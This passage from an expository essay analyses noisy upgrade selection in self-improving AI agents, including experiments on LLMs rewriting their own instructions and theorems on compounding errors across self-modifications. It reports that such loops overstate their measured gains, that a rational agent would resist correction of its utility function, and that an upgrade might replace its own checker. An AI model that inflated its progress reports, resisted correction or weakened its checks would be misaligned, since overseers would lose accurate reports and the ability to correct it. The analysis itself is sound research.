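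Shrinkage can also change which upgrade the agent should choose. Suppose upgrades are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A radical new algorithm has an estimated value of 12 with a standard error of 10, and a small change to the current algorithm has an estimated value of 9 with a standard error of 3. The posterior means are 2.4 and 6.6, so the agent should prefer the small change. If each upgrade uses resources worth 5, only the small change is worthwhile. Without the correction, the agent would tend to favour the upgrades it understands least, because their estimates vary most.

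The disappointment returns if the prior is wrong. Suppose an estimate of 10 has a standard error of 5, and the agent again assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 5, so its posterior mean is 5. If the true standard deviation is only 2, upgrades with this estimate are worth 1.4 on average.

An agent can try to learn the prior from the options themselves. Smith and Winkler do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does a similar paper discussed in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. Estimates vary partly because the options differ and partly because of error, so if the estimates have a variance of 20 and the errors a variance of 16, the true values have a variance of about 4. This works with many options but badly with a few. With only four options, the variance of the estimates would fall below 16 about half the time, and the agent would conclude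 that the options don't differ.

### Noise inside a single estimate

Noise can also inflate the estimated value of a single computation, before the agent compares it with any other. The VOC formula uses the value of the best action under each possible later belief. If the agent has only noisy estimates of the actions' values, the action that looks best will often be one it has overestimated.

For example, suppose an agent knows that its present choice is worth 0.5, and a computation would leave two actions worth exactly 0.5 each, so the computation is worth nothing. If the agent estimates each action's value with an independent error of 0.1, the higher of the two estimates averages 0.556. The computation then appears worth 0.056, and the agent will run it even if doing so lowers its payoff by 0.03.

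The formula treats all variation in the estimates as a chance to choose better. This is correct for real differences between actions but not for noise, which biases the result upward. Averaging over more possible beliefs doesn't help if the estimates under each belief stay as noisy as before. The agent can avoid this bias by using one set of simulations to pick the action and a separate set to estimate its value. Short lookahead biases the result downward, but the two biases have different causes, so we shouldn't expect them to cancel.

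### A model of keeping whatever scores better

Many self-improving systems propose a few changes to themselves, test them on a small set of questions, and keep the best one if it scores higher than the current version. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this step. Each of K candidates has a true gain over the current version, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The measured gain adds an error with standard deviation e. If the errors are independent, the winner's lead over the average candidate is

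measured lead = κ × √(s² + e²), true lead = h² × measured lead,

on average, where κ is the expected highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates.

Suppose four candidates have a true spread of 2 percentage points and are measured with an error of 4. The winner's measured lead is then 1.03 × 4.47, or 4.6 points. Since h² is 4/20, only a fifth of that lead, or 0.9 points, is real.

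The agent also has to decide whether the winner is better than the current version. If the average proposal makes the agent 1 point worse, the winner's posterior mean is positive only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e² / s² = 1 × 16/4 = 4 points.

The table applies the model to two rules, greedy acceptance of any measured gain and the 4-point threshold.

| Adopt the winner if its measured gain is | How often the agent adopts | Measured gain when it adopts | True gain when it adopts | True gain per decision |
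|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 88% | 4.3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Above 4 | 43% | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The greedy agent adopts a change nearly every time and estimates that it has gained more than 4 points, but it has gained almost nothing. The threshold quadruples the true gain per decision but doesn't make the measured gains more accurate, so an agent that uses it still has to shrink those measurements before reporting its progress.

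If adopting the change uses resources, the threshold rises by more than the value of those resources. For resources equivalent to 1 point, the expected true gain must exceed 1 point, so the measured gain must exceed 9. The threshold is also sensitive to the prior. Ignoring these resources, an agent that thinks the true spread is 4 points instead of 2 would set the threshold at 1 point, and one that thinks proposals are harmless on average would set it at 0.

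Testing more candidates can inflate the measured gain without increasing the true one. Suppose the agent divides the same total number of test questions among 16 candidates instead of 4. Each candidate then gets a quarter as many questions, and the error doubles to 8 points. The winner's measured lead rises from 4.6 to 14.6 points, while its true lead falls slightly, from 0.92 to 0.86.

Hu and Tang's full model includes an error shared by all candidates, because the agent compares them with the same current version on the same questions. If the current version was unlucky on those questions, every candidate looks better than it is. Suppose half of the error variance in the example is shared, and all four candidates show a gain of 5 points. The posterior mean for each is then about −0.5, so the agent should keep its current version. With independent errors, the same scores would give a posterior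 mean of 0.2.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the model on language models that rewrote their own instructions. Most runs used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the language model saw four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions. The system tested them on a selection set, which it reused in every round, and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction.

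Hu and Tang also measured each rewrite's true effect on 600 items not used for selection. The first rewrite often helped. On TREC, 75 to 100 percent of first rewrites were improvements. Only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting, and the average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Rewrites by stronger models did little better. When the selection set had 16 items, the winner's true lead over the other candidates was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured lead.

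The selection model predicted this share well, with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and several sizes of selection set. However, Hu and Tang took the spread and the noise from the same runs, so this tests the model's form more than its ability to forecast. A harder test used priors from separate pilot runs to predict how much the measured gain of a first-round change would exceed its true gain. With 16 items, the model predicted 9.0 points and the actual average was 9.1. Predictions for individual settings were less accurate. On Banking77, the model predicted 7.0 points and the actual figure was 12.9, though this came from only four changes. An agent could therefore use such a model to correct its estimates on average, but shouldn't rely on the correction for any one upgrade.

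Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance and eight runs of 20 rounds in each setting. The table shows the results of greedy acceptance in percentage points. "Excess" is the final score on the selection set minus accuracy on the held-out items.

| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
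| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

When the selection set had 16 items, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than true accuracy. A set of 256 items cut the difference to between 1 and 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly. The larger selection set made the scores much more accurate on every dataset, but it clearly improved the true gains only on TREC; more precise testing can't help much when few of the proposals are good.

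The overstatement also occurs when the starting instruction is competent. Hu and Tang tested this with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 items, it appeared to gain 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but its true accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points.

They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing program for improving instructions. On TREC, with 16 items and a budget of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA collected 91 candidates and appeared to gain 45.0 points, but the true gain was 18.5. With 256 items and the same budget, it collected only nine candidates and appeared to gain 17.0 points, and the true gain was 19.0. As in the calculation with 16 candidates, a wider and less precise search produced a much higher score but about the same true improvement.

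### Why stricter rules didn't help

If greedy acceptance adopts too many harmful changes, a stricter rule should do better. Hu and Tang tried three such rules. The first adopted a change only if the new version was significantly better than the current one under McNemar's test. The second chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. The third shrank the measured gains using a prior from pilot runs and adopted the best candidate only if its measured gain and posterior mean were both positive.

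None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the rule based on shrinkage ended an average of 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance over 32 pairs of runs, with a 95 percent interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. The rule with two halves ended 1.6 points behind. The significance test did worst on TREC, where it trailed by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. It was so strict that it adopted only three changes in 16 runs and missed most of the early improvements.

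Shrinkage did help in single decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Hu and Tang drew a new set of 16 items for each decision. Greedy acceptance lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points per decision. The shrinkage-based rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it adopted changes in 8 percent of decisions instead of 44 percent. More than half of the changes it adopted were still harmful.

The results may differ because the whole runs reused their selection set. The current instruction was usually selected partly through luck on those same items, so a new candidate has to beat an inflated score. This already acts as a threshold, so adding another may reject too many good changes. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in, but they didn't isolate it experimentally.

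The priors may also have been poor. On GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run, the shrinkage rule ended 5.7 points behind greedy acceptance. In single decisions with 16 items, a prior from a different language model on the same task still gave an average gain of 0.25 points, but a prior from a different task gave only 0.04. An agent that judges a new kind of upgrade by its experience of old ones may therefore gain little.

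### What fresh test items repair

If reusing the selection set is part of the problem, the agent could draw new items in every round. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with three runs and 64 items per round. Compared with reusing the items, the system adopted twice as many changes, 39 percent of them were harmful instead of 25 percent, and the final true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This result doesn't support the idea that fresh items alone improve the choices. It is only weak evidence that they make the choices worse, because there were few runs and the fresh-item runs also had fewer valid candidates per round.

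Fresh items were much more useful for measuring progress. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang tested the original and current instructions on items the system had never used for selection. With 64 such items, this took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a run with a 16-item selection set used to test its candidates. It removed the average overstatement of 10.8 points and cut the typical error (the root mean square) from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

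An error of 5.7 points is still large, since the average true gain in these runs was 6.2. Doubling the audit to 128 items would reduce the error only to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. An agent could instead shrink each estimated gain using only the scores it already has. This removed nearly all of the average overstatement too, but the typical error was 10.7 points. Shrinking the estimates also can't detect an error that all the candidates share, which requires new items.

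The agent must also not use the audit items to make later choices. If it tries many upgrades and keeps the one that does best on the audit, the audit becomes another selection set.

### Giving a bad upgrade several chances

Repeating a test can make a decision more reliable or less so, depending on how the agent combines the results. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives the example of a bad candidate that has a 1/4 chance of passing a test each time. If the agent tests it three times, independently, and accepts it after any pass, the chance of accepting it is

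1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64,

or about 58 percent. If the agent instead requires a majority of passes, the chance falls to 5/32, or about 16 percent. An agent that keeps resubmitting a rejected upgrade is using the first rule, perhaps without noticing. The majority rule helps only if the tests are independent. Asking the same flawed judge three times may just produce the same mistake three times.

A similar calculation applies to a series of different upgrades. Lu shows that the chance of accepting at least one bad upgrade is at most the sum of the chances at each decision, provided each of those chances takes into account everything that happened before. To keep the total to at most 5 percent over 20 decisions, the agent can allow a 0.25 percent chance at each one.

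Such a guarantee can require a lot of testing. Lu's rule for how large a measured gain must be uses a bound that holds even when scores vary as much as possible. Under this rule, accepting an upgrade on a measured gain of 4 points takes about 7,500 fresh items per decision, even if the test perfectly represents the agent's later problems. A rule based on the actual variability of the scores could require fewer items, because two versions of an agent usually give the same answer to most questions.

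Reusing a test can make an upgrade look better than it is, even if the test stays secret. Suppose a hidden test is one task chosen at random from eight, and each of eight candidates can do only one of the tasks, with no two able to do the same one. Each candidate alone has a 1/8 chance of passing. But if the agent tries them all on the same hidden task, one is certain to pass, and that candidate will fail seven eighths of later problems. If the agent draws a new task for each candidate, the chance that at least one passes is still 66 percent.

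Fresh tests also can't correct the error that comes from measuring the wrong thing. Lu's rule therefore adds an allowance for the difference between the test and actual use. The agent has to justify that allowance separately, because more results from a misleading test only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

### What carries over to larger upgrades

Rewriting an instruction is a weak stand-in for enlarging an agent's capacity to reason. The language model stays the same, with the same speed and knowledge, and the new instruction only changes how it uses them. Hu and Tang did not test coding tasks or agents that act over many steps, and their largest model had 27 billion parameters. They make no claims about recursive self-improvement.

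The finding that most changes do harm is specific to their experiments. A new instruction can easily confuse a model, but a faster processor that runs the same program seldom makes its answers worse. The spread of true gains may also be much larger for major upgrades. If the spread were 10 points and the measurement error were still 4, 86 percent of the winner's measured lead would be real, and the agent would need to shrink it only slightly. The stricter rules failed in long runs on one small selection set, so they may not fail for an agent choosing a processor, which makes few such decisions and doesn't usually use the same questions for all of them.

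The bias itself carries over, because it depends only on the number of candidates, how much they differ and how noisy the estimates are. The noise may be greater for a large upgrade. Hu and Tang's system could run every rewrite before deciding, but an agent that can't try out an upgrade has to rely on a forecast, which it can't make more accurate just by testing more items.

An upgrade is worth more when the agent has many problems ahead, but any overestimate of its gain is also multiplied across those problems. Suppose an agent has 200 problems ahead, a right answer is worth 1 unit, and the selected upgrade shows a gain of 4.3 percentage points, as in the table for the two rules. The agent would value the upgrade at 8.6 units and would give up 5 units to adopt it. Under the prior in that example, the true gain would average about 0.1 units, so the agent would lose about 4.9 units on average.

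Errors shared across estimates are also likely to matter more. If an agent values every upgrade using the same self-model, and that model overestimates the benefits of upgrading, all of its estimates will be too high. The agent may still rank the upgrades correctly, but comparing them with one another won't show when it would do better to keep its present version.

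## Do errors grow over a series of upgrades?

An agent that misjudges one upgrade may have to choose the next with a worse program, so a small error could lead to larger ones. Whether this happens depends on the kind of error. If the agent always makes the best choice according to slightly false beliefs, the most it can lose stays the same however often it changes itself. If it sometimes fails to make the best choice by its own standards, the possible loss can grow exponentially until the agent achieves nothing.

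### Why a perfect reasoner can safely change itself

Both results build on a theorem about perfectly rational agents from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). In the paper's model, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that will control it at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes each step count for less than the one before. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

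Their example is a chess program that gets a reward for winning. A bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it makes the replacement and no longer has a reason to win. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will stay in control. It therefore assigns the same value to making the replacement as to not making it, and may make it by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account how each new policy would act. It keeps its utility function because it would stop trying to win after the replacement.

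Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is the best possible, every later policy acts just as well as the first one would have:

Q(h, πₜ) = Q(h, π₁),

where h is the history so far, πₜ is the policy in control at step t, and Q is the expected utility from then on, as judged by the first utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy chooses perfectly and considers a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected utility than the first policy. A perfect chooser rejects it, so the next policy also chooses perfectly.

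The option to self-modify therefore neither harms nor helps this agent, as was the case for Hibbard's agent that could plan exactly. Everitt and colleagues mention that a change could save computing time without altering the agent's behaviour. Their model does not penalize the use of computing time, so it gives such an upgrade no value.

### Four kinds of imperfection

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak drop the assumption of perfect rationality. They consider four ways an agent can fall short of it, and work out the most the agent could lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could do from there. They value this loss as of step t, without discounting it for earlier steps.

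| Imperfection | Largest possible loss | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The first policy's choices fall short of the best by up to ε in total | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but at most 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at first, 10 eventually |
| The utility function is wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| The predicted probabilities are wrong by up to ε per step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| The discount factor is too low | Depends on both discount factors | – |

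The size of ε means something different in each row, so the rows don't show which imperfection is worst. But only the first limit depends on t.

The last kind of agent is too impatient. If the right discount factor is 0.95 and the agent uses 0.9, it may prefer seven good steps now to an endless run of good steps that starts afterwards. At worst it loses about 8.5 out of a possible 20, which is a large loss but doesn't grow with time. This figure comes from the full theorem, because the paper's shorter formula is missing a minus sign. An agent with several imperfections can lose up to the sum of the separate limits, so its total limit grows with time if one of those imperfections is an error of choice.

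### How the two limits arise

The growth comes from discounting. Suppose the agent will lose δ from step t onwards, measured at step t. Measured at step 1, the same loss is only γᵗ⁻¹δ. If the first policy falls short of the best by at most ε, then γᵗ⁻¹δ can't exceed ε, so

δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

This is the only restriction on δ apart from the ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), since no agent can lose more than everything. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the limits are:

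| Step | Error of choice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1.65 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 1.65 |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to the growing limit. In their example, each version of the agent hands over to the next. With these numbers, the first 66 versions earn 1 per step, and all later versions earn nothing. At step 67, the agent has lost all it could still have earned, worth 10. Discounted to step 1, that loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01, so the first version still meets its standard.

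The limit applies to the average loss over everything the agent might observe, so the loss in a single case can be much larger. For example, the first version could choose a successor that fails completely after an observation that has probability 0.001. The agent would lose 9 after that observation, but only 0.009 on average.

By contrast, Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to an agent that has false beliefs but chooses perfectly given those beliefs. By the agent's own beliefs, every successor chooses as well as the first version would have, so the agent never adopts a successor that it considers worse. Its loss comes only from errors in its beliefs.

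That difference has a fixed limit. If the agent's predictions are wrong by up to ε at each step, the chance that these errors make n steps turn out differently from its predictions is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Adding up the discounted utility at stake shows that the agent can misjudge the value of any policy by at most 0.83 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. It may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses by that much each, so it can lose at most twice that, or about 1.65, whether it is at step 1 or step 1,000.

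A constant limit can still be high. If the predictions are wrong by up to 0.1 instead of 0.01, the limit rises to 9.5 out of 10, and the guarantee is almost useless from the start.

### Which kind of error is a wrong estimate?

A wrong estimate of an upgrade's value can contain both kinds of error. One kind is a false belief about the world. The agent may be wrong about the number or mix of later problems, the harm from delay or the price of a processor. If the agent and its successors act on these false beliefs consistently, the possible loss stays constant.

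But the agent may also be wrong about how well the new program would reason. In the model, this counts as an error of choice, because a perfect reasoner could work out from any program's code what it would do, just as it would know Savage's digit of π. Short lookahead and noise in comparing several candidates are also errors of choice. So most of the errors specific to upgrades are the kind that can grow.

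The agent can improve its prospects by using the same estimation method throughout. The argument about false beliefs applies whatever the cause of the errors, as long as the estimated value of every option is close to the truth at every step and each version chooses the option with the highest estimate.

Suppose every estimate is within 3 units of the true value. The agent might value one upgrade at 10 when it is worth 7, and another at 9 when it is worth 12. It would choose the first and lose 5 units. It can never lose more than 6 units on one choice. Losses over ten choices could add up to 60 units, but the limit on each loss stays the same as long as the estimates remain within 3 units.

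This accuracy may be hard to maintain, because each upgrade can make the agent less like the earlier versions whose experience shaped its self-model. If the largest error grows by 20 percent with each upgrade, it reaches 15.5 units by the tenth, and the agent could then lose 31 units on a single choice. If the largest error instead shrinks by 20 percent with each upgrade, it falls to 0.4 units by the tenth. The long-run forecast therefore depends more on whether upgrades make the agent better or worse at judging further upgrades than on the first estimate.

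Knowing that its reasoning is imperfect may not help the agent much, because, as Tětek and colleagues point out, any reasoning about the error is subject to the same error. They suggest studying whether agents that can reason more accurately about their own limits than about the rest of the world would be more reluctant to modify themselves.

### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The growing limit describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would lose so much. An agent that loses 0.001 at every step also falls short by 0.01 in total, and its loss never grows. The loss grows only if the errors fall mostly on later steps. This is a real possibility for an agent that saves computation by ignoring distant consequences, but random mistakes wouldn't necessarily follow that pattern. For random errors in beliefs, Tětek and colleagues construct a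 case in which the agent loses about 0.11 on average, compared with the limit of 1.65. They give no similar result for random errors of choice.

The limit grows faster when the discount factor is lower. With ε at 0.01, it reaches its ceiling after about 8 steps if γ is 0.5, but only after about 916 if γ is 0.99. If the agent counts all of its later problems equally, as in Horvitz and Breese's lifetime formula, the same derivation gives a limit of ε at every step. But that agent has to come within ε of the best result over its whole life, which is much harder. An agent that uses a low discount factor only to make planning easier should be careful about permanent changes, because their worst effects may come so late that the discount makes them look negligible.

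The model also lets the agent adopt almost any policy at any step. The same limits apply to an agent with fewer options, but it may be unable to reach them. Tětek and colleagues reply that an agent with limited means could still make almost any change given enough time. In any case, the growth doesn't depend on the number of changes. A single bad upgrade at step 66 could do as much harm as the chain of 67 versions.

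Outside correction would limit how far errors can grow. If an independent checker examined the agent every 20 steps and restored a version within 0.01 of the best, the possible loss would restart from 0.01 each time and never exceed 0.07. The model has no such checker. Everitt and colleagues also note that a realistic agent would resist attempts to change its utility function, even if its designers had specified it wrongly. The agent would judge the correction by its current utility function and count it as a loss.

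The assumption that matters most for upgrades is that changing the policy never increases the agent's capacity to reason. Tětek and colleagues' agent starts within ε of the best possible result, so no upgrade can improve its result by more than ε. The agent in Horvitz and Breese's model starts far below the best possible result, so it has much more to gain, and a better program might also make fewer mistakes when choosing. The growing limit is therefore a warning about what a small initial error permits, but an agent can't use it to determine whether a series of real upgrades would do more good than harm.

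### When more capacity makes learning worse

An upgrade can also improve the agent's current results while making it worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study this for agents that learn rules from examples and can change the family of rules they consider. They use "capacity" to mean how many different patterns a family can fit. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the family can label in every possible way.

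The threshold rules in Li and colleagues' task have a VC dimension of 1. A threshold can give a single input either label, but it can't give the lower of two inputs the label 1 and the higher the label 0. Interval rules have a VC dimension of 2, and rules made of up to k separate intervals have a VC dimension of 2k. An agent that keeps allowing more intervals can raise its capacity without limit.

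If a family of rules has a finite VC dimension, a fixed number of examples is enough for the agent to find, with high probability, a rule almost as good as the best in the family, whatever the distribution of inputs and labels. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number is enough for every distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the combined set of rules from every family it might adopt has a finite VC dimension.

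An early version of the theorem required only a limit on each family separately, which isn't enough. An agent could repeatedly replace its whole family with the one rule that fits its latest data perfectly. Each family would contain a single rule and have a VC dimension of 0, but the agent could end up with any rule, so it would just be memorizing its data. The revised version corrects this.

Wang and colleagues' agent accepts a change if it can prove that the change raises its utility immediately. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it ignores every later effect.

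For example, an agent sees one label for each of 16 inputs. A threshold rule is correct, but noise flips one label in eight, so two of the 16 are wrong. The rule therefore fits 87.5 percent of the labels. Adding an exception for each wrong label raises the fit to 100 percent, an apparent gain of 12.5 points. But new labels at those two inputs will match the exceptions only one time in eight. If all inputs are equally likely to recur, the agent's accuracy on new labels falls from 87.5 to 78.1 percent.

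Wang and colleagues also prove that capacity can grow without limit under this decision rule, but they make the strong assumption that the agent's utility includes a bonus for capacity itself and that some change can always increase capacity without worsening the fit. The agent keeps accepting such changes because each one raises its utility. Without the bonus, an agent with 16 labels could accept at most 16 improvements in fit, because each would have to correct at least one error. Removing the bonus therefore slows the process but doesn't make it safe, since more data could allow further changes and a single change could still increase capacity enormously.

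An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well, but there is some distribution on which it would need more examples than it has. Large neural networks often generalize well despite having far more capacity than such guarantees allow. Wang and colleagues reply that repeated expansion accumulates risk in a way that a single large model doesn't, but their theorem doesn't establish this. The theorem also doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a richer family never lowered the expected score before the deduction for using it. Li and colleagues' learner had accurate prior probabilities, while Wang and colleagues' agent uses the rule that best fits its data.

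The experiments add little. In the early version of the paper, a system whose capacity grew without limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one with a cap. The paper calls this a 17 percent improvement, though the reduction is closer to 14 percent. Two final scores can't show whether the harm built up over many changes or came from one bad change. In a second experiment, which kept the family of rules fixed, a learner that continued training after another had stopped had a larger gap between its results on training data and on new data. The revised version leaves the experiments out.

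Some upgrades don't carry this risk. A faster processor leaves the family of rules unchanged, so the agent needs the same number of examples but processes them faster. Changing the learning algorithm also avoids the risk if the family stays fixed, its VC dimension is finite, and the new algorithm still finds the rule that best fits the data. But the guarantee can fail on a machine with too little memory, even for threshold rules, because the machine may be unable to store the threshold's value.

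### Looking beyond the immediate gain

For single computations, the myopic estimate was a lower bound because the agent could always stop and act. This argument fails for an upgrade that weakens later learning. A myopic agent can overvalue such an upgrade, even if it measures the immediate gain exactly, because it ignores the later loss. The agent can limit the loss by keeping its old family of rules and returning to it, but only if it notices that its predictions have become worse.

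Wang and colleagues propose two tests for every change. The new version must beat the old one by a sufficient margin on separate validation examples, and its family of rules must stay within a larger family whose VC dimension is at most K. The agent must choose this larger family before it sees the validation examples. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least a chosen amount τ. If the error rate starts at 30 percent, the best possible rate is 10 percent and τ is 2 points, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

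This guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of changes grows, because the margin allows for errors in measuring every rule in the larger family at once. The agent can also reuse the same validation examples. But the margin may be very large. If K is 10 and the unspecified constant in the formula is 1, about 5,200 validation examples are enough to measure every rule to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence. A new version would then have to beat the old one by 10 points plus τ. An agent with few examples would reject most useful upgrades.

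The cap can also exclude good hypotheses. The revised theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best rule in its final family, and a much better rule may lie outside that family. Wang and colleagues suggest raising K as the agent collects more data, for example in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. This lets the agent consider richer hypotheses once it has enough evidence to choose among them.

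Both tests work only if the agent can't weaken them. Wang and colleagues require either that the tests never change or that every change preserves the same cap. Otherwise, the earlier problem of an upgrade that replaces its own checker remains, because a cap on the family of rules doesn't solve it.

Growing capacity can also make outside correction less effective. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to human feedback and other signals people use to correct AI agents. An agent whose capacity grows without limit may fit every correction it receives without applying the lesson to new cases. A checker that returned every 20 steps might then find the same kinds of error each time. Restoring an earlier version would still work, because it doesn't depend on the agent's ability to learn from correction.
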